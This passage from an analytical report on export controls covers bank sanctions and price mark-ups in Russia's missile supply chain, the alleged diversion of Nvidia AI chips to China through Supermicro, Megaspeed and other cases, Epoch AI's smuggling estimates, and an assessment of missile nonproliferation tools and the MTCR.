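In December 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's military industry. Sanctions threaten a bank more than a front company, which a trader can replace in weeks. A bank cannot replace its access to dollars, and losing it would cost far more than the bank earns from a few Russian customers. The threat also makes banks check buyers unknown to American officials.

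Russian imports surged at the end of 2023, then declined even though demand in Russia was strong. EconPol's *Russia Monitor* (2024) attributes the decline to payment difficulties with third countries, which the American orders had made worse.

The clearest effect was in India. In 2023 Russia bought $1 million to $10 million of certain high-priority electronics there each month, mainly discrete components, navigation equipment and cameras. By June 2024 monthly purchases had reached $69 million. In July the US deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly wrote to India's banking association with a thinly veiled threat against banks that financed such trade. Sales rose to $137 million in August, then fell 95 percent to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the sanctions threat, though they acknowledge that Russia and India were also trying to balance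 their trade. The August peak fits that explanation if banks were still settling earlier orders.

Banking pressure therefore closed a route that had been open for less than a year, but it had much less effect on the Chinese route. Trade between China and Russia reached a record $254 billion in 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2026), though much of the increase since 2021 came from higher prices. The prices China charged Russia for high-priority goods also did not jump immediately after the order, as they probably would have if Chinese sellers had suddenly faced a much greater risk of losing their banks. Still, a source close to the Russian government complained to Reuters that China sometimes "stops payments", so Russian buyers could not count on payments to China going through.

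### What Russia pays

A mark-up is the extra amount a restricted buyer pays for goods that others can buy freely. If enforcement improves, fewer sellers should be willing to take the risk, and those who remain should charge more. Mark-ups are therefore a possible measure of how well controls work. Unlike shipment counts, they can show that controls are putting pressure on a trade even if it continues.

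The best-known figures come from the Bank of Finland. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 percent while the quantity fell by 13 percent, so the price doubled (Fortune 2025). The price of tapered roller bearings nearly quadrupled. Turkish sellers charged Russia 25 to 55 percent more for sanctioned goods than they charged other customers. In *From sanctions to price surges*, Korhonen and Simola (2025) conclude that the bans were effective even when the seller's own government had not imposed them.

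Emlinger and Lefebvre found that Russia's import prices for high-priority goods rose by 122 percent. They argue that most of the general price increase became profit for exporters, mainly those who were already selling to Russia. New suppliers charged less, which suggests that Russia was also getting worse goods.

The newest estimate is larger and harder to interpret. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) finds that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300 percent more for high-priority goods than China's other customers did. But compared with what the rest of the world pays all suppliers, Russia's mark-up was below 50 percent for most of the war and seems to have fallen recently. The two figures differ partly because Russia gets better prices from its non-Chinese suppliers, especially for electronics. The results also depend heavily on method. A single customs code can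 include both cheap and expensive products, so Russia's average price rises if it buys more of the expensive ones. In 2021, Russia was already paying China more than other customers did.

High mark-ups do not necessarily reflect good enforcement either. The Chinese mark-up grew along with China's share of Russia's imports, and it also settled near 300 percent for computer-controlled machine tools, which Russia can buy almost nowhere else. China may be exploiting its market position. A falling mark-up could likewise mean either laxer enforcement or more competition among sellers.

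The cost of chips also matters little to a missile program. If a Kh-101 contains 250 foreign chips that normally cost $10 each, and Russia pays four times as much, the extra cost is $7,500 a missile. Even at 87 missiles a month, a figure Ukrainian intelligence gave for July 2026, that comes to about $8 million a year, less than a thousandth of what Russia spent on high-priority goods in 2023. If the chips normally cost $100 each, the extra cost would still be less than a hundredth of that spending. Mark-ups on bearings and machine tools hurt more, because Russia needs them across its whole arms industry.

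### Missile output

Most estimates of Russia's missile production come from Ukrainian military intelligence, which has a motive to overstate the threat because Ukraine needs more air-defence missiles. In July 2024 it put output of the Iskander-M, a ballistic missile with a range of about 500 km, at 720 to 840 a year. Procurement documents that emerged later suggest orders of only 598 and 643, according to Missile Matters' *How Many Ballistic Missiles Is Russia Producing?*. In June 2026 the agency said Russia planned up to 700 that year, the same number as in 2025 (Romanenko, 2026, *Russia can launch up to 100 ballistic missiles against Ukraine per month*). Iskander-M production seems to have been roughly steady since 2024.

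Russia has increased its output of the Kh-101, but by an uncertain amount. NV's *Ukrainian intelligence data reveals drop in monthly Russian missile manufacturing* (2026) cites Ukrainian intelligence figures of 70 a month in April 2026 and 60 in July. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia exceeding monthly production targets for key missiles by 10–20%* reported that, weeks later, the agency's deputy head said Russia had built 87 in July against a target of 72. By October the monthly target was above 80, and the agency believed that Russia could make more than 200 ballistic and cruise missiles of all types a month (h.ua's *Росія нарощує запаси ракет і випускає понад 200 одиниць на місяць* (2026)).

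Russia's missile launches are easier to count than its missile production. In the month before 23 November 2026, Russia fired 153 ballistic missiles at Ukraine, according to RBC-Ukraine's *One ballistic missile per five hours* (2026). Its pre-war stock could not have sustained attacks on this scale for almost five years.

### Whether a higher price is a success

Emlinger and Lefebvre argue that critics judge the bans by the wrong standard. They say a trade ban that only some countries join cannot reasonably aim to stop imports, except for a few very sensitive products, and that the cost it imposes is the higher price. Russia cannot spend the money it overpays for a bearing on something else. A senior Western sanctions official similarly told the Financial Times that the mark-ups limit how much sensitive technology Moscow can buy.

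The governments that imposed the 2022 bans said they wanted to weaken Russia's ability to fight, but Russia now fires newly built missiles in large numbers. By that test, the controls on chips have largely failed. They sharply reduced supply for some months in 2022 and have made chips more expensive since, but missile factories are supplied first, so the shortages and higher prices fall on other Russian firms. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the responsible agencies set targets for the Russia controls and measure progress against them. Without targets, officials can cite whichever measure favors the controls, such as higher prices when imports recover or lower imports when Russia keeps firing missiles.

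Russia might have built even more missiles without the bans, and its factories show signs of difficulty. Militarnyi's *Russia Increases Kh-101 Missile Production Despite Component Shortages* cites a private intelligence firm that found shortages of key parts. Factories have had to take back defective batches of the Kh-101, and Russia has suspended production of another missile, the Kinzhal, because of accuracy problems, according to the Ukrainian estimates. Poor substitutes for Western parts could cause such faults, but so could the rush to expand production. Ukraine has also been bombing the plants. Militarnyi's *Strikes Against the Military Industry and Sanctions Derail Russia’s Plans* blames both the strikes and sanctions for missed Iskander-M production targets in 2024 and 2025. The aviation expert who described the July 2026 dip on Radio NV attributed it to the strikes.

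## Nvidia chips diverted to China

The foreign chips in a Russian cruise missile are cheap, often old and sold by the million, and one missile needs a few hundred at most. Nvidia's AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a company that trains large models needs thousands of them, preferably the newest. Buying on that scale leaves records such as wire transfers, customs entries and warehouse leases, which prosecutors, journalists and researchers have used to reconstruct much of the trade since 2023. Most of what they describe is still allegation.

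### From Nvidia to a data centre

Most customers buy Nvidia's chips inside complete servers. Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus build the chips into servers, which they sell to data-centre operators directly or through distributors and resellers. Nvidia also sells directly to some operators. Operators may use the servers themselves or rent them out as a cloud service.

Until November 2026, a server maker generally needed no licence to ship to a company in Malaysia or Singapore unless that company had a Chinese parent. The maker relied mostly on the buyer to say who the final user was and who owned it. An intermediary could therefore avoid much of the scrutiny by declaring itself the final user.

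To divert chips to China, a front company or a cooperative data-centre operator places the order, a logistics firm repacks the machines in a third country, and dealers inside China sell them on. Chinese law does not forbid these sales, so the dealers advertise. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, compiles press reports from 2024. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops in August. Many sellers had only dozens of chips a month, but one described a single order for 2,000.

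### The Tampa and Houston cases

Federal agents arrested four men in November 2025 over a small operation in Tampa, Florida. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, from September 2023 the men used Janford Realtor LLC, which two of them owned, as a front to buy controlled chips. Fortune (2025) reports that they allegedly looked for customers in China before ordering through Janford and another American company. The chips travelled from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand.

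Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, says the group received $3.89 million from China by wire and exported 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. Epoch AI counts the 400 A100s as only 126 H100-equivalents. The case is mainly useful for showing how little a front company needs.

Hao Global, a company near Houston, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The U.S. Department of Justice says Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. According to Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025), workers in several American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". Dennis adds that the shipping papers called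 some of the goods "adapter modules". Fox 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reports that Hsu and his company received more than $50 million from China and Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

The $160 million figure includes attempted exports. Agents seized more than $50 million worth of chips, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Epoch AI infers from the plea deal that 1,776 chips reached China. At about $25,000 each, the H100 price implied by Epoch AI's figures, those chips would be worth about $44 million, a little over a quarter of the $160 million. Prosecutors have charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, with conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI firm.

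The Justice Department announced the Houston case in December 2025, on the same day President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The Wire China pointed out that many of the smuggled chips were H200s.

### Supermicro's servers

The largest case became public in March 2026. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of an American server maker, with conspiring to send its servers to China. They also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors did not name the company, but Supermicro acknowledged that all three were associated with it (Rubenfeld 2026, *Deception, ‘dummy servers’ enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges*).

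The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Brokers found the customers in China. Liaw and Chang then had executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order the servers in the company's name. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its site in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

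Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they give no definite value for the rest of what went there. They also say that Company-1 had no room to store or use the servers, and that brokers diverted most of them. If they are right, well over $1 billion worth was diverted. On Epoch AI's conversion, the $510 million alone would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents, sixteen times what Hao Global got through.

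This case differs from most of the missile cases because company insiders allegedly took part. Helmy and Karl Lee had to deceive American suppliers or banks from outside, but prosecutors say a director responsible for developing this company's business helped deceive its own compliance staff, who had to approve each allocation of servers. Liaw is awaiting trial and Chang is a fugitive.

Another indictment that month concerned a smaller plan to buy servers from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* says the three defendants "sought" millions of dollars' worth of chips, which does not show how many they got. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies the likely supplier, again, as Supermicro.

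### Earthmade and Megaspeed

Agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in southern California, on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) accuses him of smuggling over $300 million worth of servers to China. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others allegedly sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore with papers naming permitted buyers. It also reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies are normally paid to carry freight and have no reason to buy servers for themselves, so those transfers should have looked strange to any bank that knew what Earthmade sold.

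In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and sent them through Kuala Lumpur. One of Lui's associates later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a Chinese buyer. At that price, about $281,000 each, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a defendant in the Supermicro case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao conspired with Liaw and Chang to divert servers, partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, reports that Shao allegedly paid for servers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who had ordered them. One customer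 was a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Shao is a fugitive.

Megaspeed was already under suspicion. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 could be in transit, in storage or in China. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls the new indictment the Trump administration's most definite allegation so far. The indictment charges three individuals but not Megaspeed.

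The case has also embarrassed Nvidia because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with Megaspeed's former head. The Justice Department says it has no evidence that Huang broke the law. Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had complied with export controls, but that he now believes people are smuggling computers with its chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

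| Case | Period of the conduct | Value named by prosecutors | Part said to have reached China | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor (Tampa) | Sept 2023–Nov 2025 | $3.89 million in payments | 400 A100s | charged Nov 2025 |
| Hao Global (Houston) | Oct 2024–May 2025 | at least $160 million, including attempts | 1,776 chips | guilty pleas Oct 2025 |
| Supermicro servers | 2024–2025 | about $2.5 billion in sales to Company-1 | at least $510 million | charged March 2026, defendant added Dec 2026 |
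| Earthmade | 2023–2024 | over $300 million | over $300 million | charged Sept 2026 |

American prosecutors have had more success reaching suspects in chip cases than they had with Karl Lee, who never left China's protection. AI servers pass through American companies, and Hsu, Liaw and Lui were all in the United States when agents came for them. But charges come months or years after the goods ship. Lui's alleged shipments were over by the end of 2024, and the machines had probably been running in China for two years when agents arrested him. A conviction at that point doesn't recover the servers, which stay useful for several years, so its value lies in deterring other resellers.

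### Epoch AI's estimate

Criminal cases cover only the smuggling that prosecutors find. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI built two separate models of the trade through the end of 2025, one for chips leaving lawful supply chains and one for chips on sale in China. Nearly every smuggled chip must pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

Epoch AI's diversion model starts from a list of public allegations, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of that. The model reduces the total because some allegations are exaggerated and some chips never arrived. It also allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China, since they are only known to be missing. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, using a median detection rate of about 25 percent.

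The model's result depends most on the share of smuggling that authorities catch. Epoch AI based its estimate of that share on tax evasion, where authorities catch about a quarter, and corporate fraud, where they catch about a third. It argues that these are better guides than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also read the records of earlier deals. The argument is reasonable, but it leaves a very wide range, from 10 to 80 percent. The model's median estimate of diverted chips is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

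The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an estimate for buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. The result is higher and even less certain, with a median of 700,000 chips and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

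Epoch AI's combined estimate from the models is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than either model's own because errors in one estimate can cancel errors in the other. That works only to the extent that the errors are independent, and both models use some of the same newspaper stories, so the true uncertainty is probably a little wider than Epoch AI's interval.

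Earlier estimates used cruder versions of the resale method. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that smuggling was still small but would grow. In 2025 its researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended their work to cover 2025.

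| Estimate | Period | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | total through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | total through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

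The three estimates agree more closely than their medians suggest, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks because each later estimate drew on the CNAS model. They differ mostly over which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and B300s, from the generation after the H100.

The Earthmade case was not on Epoch AI's list in April 2026. AI servers usually hold eight chips, so if Lui's were H100 machines, the $300 million would come to roughly 8,500 chips. That would add more than a quarter to everything on the list apart from Supermicro and Megaspeed, which supports the assumption that much smuggling from 2024 was still undiscovered. But the list may also count some servers twice. Epoch AI treated Company-1 and Megaspeed as different companies with different suppliers, and so added their chips together. In the December indictment,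 prosecutors say that orders for Megaspeed were part of the same conspiracy as Company-1's, so both figures may include some of the same servers.

Epoch AI estimates that China's lawful imports and domestic production came to a little over a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would have increased China's AI computing power by about half and made up a third of the total. At the top of the interval, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled. But the median is about 3 percent of the world's stock, roughly what one American company, xAI, had at the time.

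### What trade records show

Customs data offer a check that does not rely on prosecutors or on dealers talking to reporters. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

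Smuggling would produce this pattern. A trader in Malaysia has reason to hide a shipment of controlled servers from Malaysian officials, who might inform the US government. The goods are legal to sell in China, so the importer there can declare them honestly. However, two countries' records of the same trade rarely match, sometimes because one country leaves out goods that pass through a free-trade zone. Epoch AI says only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling.

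The missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, if all the servers held AI chips and cost about what Epoch AI assumes in its other cases. That is up to a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate, through one country. Prosecutors did not say where in Southeast Asia Company-1 is, so some of these servers may be Company-1's, and the figures cannot simply be added.

C4ADS (2026), an American research group that traces illicit networks, searched public documents for individual chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Suppliers with no credentials had included the chips in much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam,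 India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

The third pathway in the C4ADS study is company ownership. The study traced a network of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China. An investigator can find such owners before any chips go missing, so this is the most useful part of the study for a licensing officer. The purchases and shipments together are worth only about $15 million, a tiny part of the trade by any estimate. But the evidence for them comes from documents rather than models, and the university purchases show that restricted chips were still reaching buyers after agents had shut down Hao Global.

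### What a smuggled chip costs

In the Russian case, the mark-up was a possible measure of how well controls worked. Price data for AI chips are scarcer, but Epoch AI's table gives some. A dealer whom reporters call Leslie Zhou sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, when the normal price was about $50 million. A dealer called Mike charged $230 million for 4,800 chips that normally cost about $180 million. Epoch AI thinks resellers may generally charge 50 to 100 percent more than the maker's price, which is much less than the 300 percent mark-up Russia paid China for some goods in 2025.

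Higher chip prices still hurt an AI company far more than they hurt a missile factory. Quadrupling the price of the foreign chips in a Kh-101 missile might add a few thousand dollars to its cost. Doubling the price of 10,000 H100s adds $250 million, and a laboratory that cannot find the money has to train with fewer chips.

But a smuggled chip could still be good value next to a lawful one. China imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits, before the United States restricted it in April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or around $82,000 each. A smuggled H100 at double the normal price cost about $50,000. This comparison favors the H100 because the unit measures only processing speed, and the H20's strength was its fast memory, which helps in running finished models. For training, though, smuggled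 H100s were probably cheaper.

Smugglers also offered newer models. The Supermicro indictment dates the diversion of B200s to April 2025, and that summer the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market and the easiest to get. The controls therefore did little to limit the quality of chips available to buyers who could pay.

### Inspections and the agency behind them

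An end-use check should have exposed Company-1, but according to prosecutors, Liaw and the others prepared for checks by filling a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers. By the time Supermicro's own auditors came in August 2025, the real servers had already left for China. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moving them onto the replicas. Prosecutors have not said whether the replicas fooled the inspectors at the time.

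UN inspectors in Iraq also relied on tags, but they had a resident team, unannounced visits and their own cameras. An inspector who announces a visit and only reads serial numbers off boxes can confirm only that the labels are there. Switching on a random sample of the machines would have been a better test. Some members of Congress would go further and require chips to have built-in location verification.

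BIS's size limits how many visits it can make. Congress gave the bureau about $191 million a year from 2023 to 2025 for all its work, from licensing to the sanctions on Russia. Each year's funding was less than half the value of the servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. In their 2025 study, Grunewald and Fist noted that the bureau had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That region includes most of the countries where these cases took place.

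BIS has faster tools than a trial. Well before the March 2026 indictment became public, it put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1. BIS can impose a hold without a jury or a defendant within reach, and a hold keeps servers out of China, which a conviction does not. But somebody first has to notice the buyer. Company-1 had bought $2.5 billion worth of equipment by then, far more than it could have housed, and a check of its electricity supply might have revealed the problem earlier.

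Nvidia also checks customers, with mixed results. Its count at Megaspeed's sites produced the best evidence that chips were missing. A broker calling himself William said a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI counts all 2,400 chips in that order as smuggled. Nvidia gains from each sale and has no power to search, so its inspections can't replace the government's.

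### Lawful ways to get the same chips

How much Chinese companies smuggle depends partly on what they can buy legally. In April 2025, the United States began to require a licence to export the H20 to China. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of banned chips reached China in the next three months, and that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth. Black-market demand seems to have dropped when Washington lifted the restriction in July.

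Beijing itself then restricted H20 imports. Epoch AI does not know whether the black market recovered as a result. China limits lawful imports of a weak American chip but allows dealers to sell smuggled units of a strong one. This seemingly contradictory policy makes more sense if the aim is to reserve ordinary demand for Chinese chipmakers while letting the best laboratories buy chips those makers cannot yet supply.

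Chinese chipmakers are far from able to replace Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest of them, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. India took twenty years to replace one Russian engine, even though the engine did not change in that time, while Chinese chipmakers are trying to catch up with a company that releases a better chip every year or two.

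In 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for H200 sales to China case by case. A company that can buy an H200 with a warranty has less reason to pay a smuggler for one. But the chip ends up in China either way, so a drop in smuggling caused by licensed sales would not mean that China had less computing power. In April 2026 Epoch AI could not yet say how many chips the new policy would allow into China.

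As of April 2026, a Chinese developer could also generally rent Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre, subject to checks on its purpose and on whether it was on a sanctions list. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude this computing power, so the 660,000 figure understates how much restricted hardware Chinese developers used, possibly by a lot.

The BIS rule of 19 November 2026, which requires licences for large-scale remote access, narrows this route. It also extended licensing to five countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the three that prosecutors name most often. A front company there can no longer get chips merely by declaring itself the final user, because an official must now approve the sale.

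Smugglers also have routes outside the five countries. C4ADS traced shipments through India and Vietnam, and the Houston group relabelled its chips in the United States. The rule may also create new customers for smugglers. Companies that rented chips in Malaysia until November must now find a licensed supplier, use Chinese chips or buy smuggled ones from a dealer. When the United States blocked legal H20 sales to China in 2025, many buyers turned to such dealers within weeks.

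## Which tools slowed the missile programs

Foreign pressure slowed several missile programs but ended only a few. Often one tool slowed a program and a different one ended it. In Argentina, European refusals to sell parts delayed Condor II, but the prospect of debt relief did more to persuade President Menem to give it up.

The table compares the cases by delay, cost, quality or quantity, and cancellation, omitting any of these that lack good evidence. The last four rows cover programs that defenders of the MTCR count among its successes.

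| Program | Main tool | Effect | Rival explanations | How the buyer adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condor II | Refusal of European parts; American leverage over Argentina's debt | Delay of several years, by a CIA forecast; cancellation in 1990–91 | Iraq stopped paying; Argentina was deep in debt | Argentina made simple parts itself; Egypt turned to North Korea |
| India's rocket engine | Sanctions on Russia and India; space business for Russia | Delay of up to 12 years; higher cost; little effect on the Agni missile | ISRO's late start; manufacturing problems | Finished Russian stages, then its own engine |
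| Brazil's launcher | Refusal of engines and guidance; offer of MTCR membership | Delay of some years; cancellation of the military missiles but not the launcher | Low funding; civilian rule; better relations with Argentina | Reported black-market purchases; joined the MTCR |
| Pakistan | Sanctions on Chinese suppliers | Probably fewer complete missiles | Weaker world trade in missiles after 1993 | Imported factories; North Korean designs |
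| North Korea | UN embargo | Probably higher cost; new foreign parts still arrive | Its exports fell mainly because buyers disappeared | East Asian resellers |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Inspection and a UN embargo | Range down from 650 km to little over 150 km; poor guidance; fewer missiles | War damage; lost oil revenue; threat of invasion | Front companies; engines from air-defence missiles; Russian engineers |
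| Iran | Designation of traders | Some added cost | Lee's possible arrest in China | New company names; home production |
| Russia since 2022 | Export bans by a coalition; threats to banks | Shortage of less than a year; higher cost; possibly more faults | Ukrainian strikes; rushed expansion | Stockpiles; resellers in China and Hong Kong |
| South Africa | Sanctions on Armscor; condition on MTCR membership | Cancellation in 1994 | End of its nuclear weapons program and of apartheid | None known |
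| Taiwan | American pressure | Cancellation of its launcher in 1990 | Doubtful economics of the launcher | Cruise missiles |
| South Korea | Agreement with the United States | Range limit of 300 km from 2001, 800 km from 2012, none since 2021 | Reliance on the American alliance | Cruise missiles; satellite launchers |
| Libya | Sanctions and negotiation | Promise of elimination in 2003, complete only after 2011 | Invasion of Iraq | Kept some missiles for years |

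### Ranking the tools

This ranking gives most weight to effects that appear in several programs and that outside events explain poorly.

Refusing to sell the subsystems that are hardest to make has the best record. Condor II, Brazil's launcher and Iraq's missiles all ran into trouble with guidance, and India waited years for its engine. These governments had different enemies, budgets and politics, so none of those factors explains their shared difficulty well. Guidance is hard for everyone, and some of the trouble would have come without an embargo. But Iraq's output of Al Samoud 2 missiles rose and fell with the supply of imported parts, as one would expect if the embargo limited it. Refusal works when few firms make the item and the buyer needs help to use it. It failed to keep ordinary electronics out of Russian and North Korean missiles.

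Offering or withholding something the target government wanted ranks second among the tools. Argentina wanted debt relief, Brazil wanted space technology, and Russia wanted satellite launches enough to give up most of its contract with India. This tool has contributed to more cancellations than any other, but the governments that accepted such offers usually had other reasons to stop, so the size of its effect is uncertain. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) argues that the MTCR can delay a program and raise its cost, but that stopping one takes separate security, diplomatic or economic incentives or punishments. Offers did not work on India, which valued its Agni missile too highly.

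Inspections probably slowed Iraq's missile program more than any tool slowed a program elsewhere, and the gap in inspections between 1998 and 2002 makes their effect unusually easy to see. Inspection ranks third because the evidence comes from one country, which had lost a war and could not refuse inspectors.

Prosecution and seizure stopped particular shipments, such as Helmy's carbon-carbon and the gyroscopes that Jordan intercepted on their way to Iraq. A government can do this only when the goods or the people are within its reach. Nobody knows how many other traders these cases deterred, so the effect may be larger than the recorded cases suggest.

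Designating firms mostly inconvenienced traders such as Karl Lee. Threatening banks did more, as the collapse of Indian electronics sales to Russia suggests.

Sanctions on supplier states slowed the missile programs least. They had little effect on North Korea. China made its promises mainly to resume launching American satellites, so its case is better evidence for incentives than for sanctions.

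### The dispute over the MTCR

Scholars disagree about how much the MTCR added to these tools. Bowen, Spector and Karp all credit it with slowing programs. Karp and Spector also believe it led governments to see stopping the spread of missiles as a duty.

Karp estimates that roughly a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s. By 2012 he saw only four candidates: Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan. He argues that technical barriers cannot explain the decline, because rockets were getting simpler and cheaper to build. Several countries that gave up long-range missiles went on to develop satellite launchers, so they evidently had the skill. He concludes that they had accepted a principle, which governments wrote down in 2002 in the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary pledge not to help ballistic missiles spread. By 2012, 134 countries had signed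 it.

This argument rules out lack of skill as the reason a country dropped its missiles, but the country may have stopped needing them. A country that no longer feared its neighbours might also drop its missiles and keep its launchers. Karp partly accepts this, saying that the decline of wars between states made large missile forces harder to justify.

The best-known critic is Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, a security scholar who had consulted for two UN expert panels on missiles. In Arms Control Today's *Looking Back*, an assessment for the regime's twentieth anniversary, he called its achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst". He was judging its larger aim of limiting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by denying states the missiles to deliver them. He was less critical of its effect on missile programs alone, and allowed that the embargo had contributed in the strongest cases.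 But he thought that Argentina, Brazil, Libya and South Africa stopped at least as much because of political change at home and safer surroundings.

Sidhu also blames the members' own companies. Iraq's declaration to the UN in December 2002 listed nine American companies, seven British and one French as suppliers of missile technology. But he does not say when they made the sales, and Iraq bought much of its missile equipment in the 1980s, some of it before the MTCR existed.

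His most serious criticism is that the regime encouraged some of the programs it was meant to stop. India officially justified its missile program partly as protection against embargoes, and Israel, India and Pakistan all tested missiles within two years of the MTCR's announcement. The tests are weak evidence, because a missile tested in 1988 had already been in development for years. India's rocket engine is better evidence, because ISRO began its own project in earnest only after the Russian sale fell through.

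Both sides agree that outside events helped. Comparing long-range rockets with cruise missiles helps separate the effect of those events from the regime's. The Cold War ended for makers of both, but governments controlled cruise missiles much less strictly. Alberque and Wright count three states with cruise missiles in 1987, and 23 states and one armed group in 2021. (The count must be leaving out anti-ship missiles such as Argentina's Exocets.) Over much of the same period, the number of countries developing long-range rockets fell. If calmer politics alone had caused that fall, the number of states with cruise missiles should have fallen too.

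The comparison is imperfect because better engines and guidance made cruise missiles more useful, while the 1991 Gulf War made ballistic missiles look less useful. The comparison still supports the regime's defenders better than a list of cancelled programs does.

### Four programs and the question of easy cases

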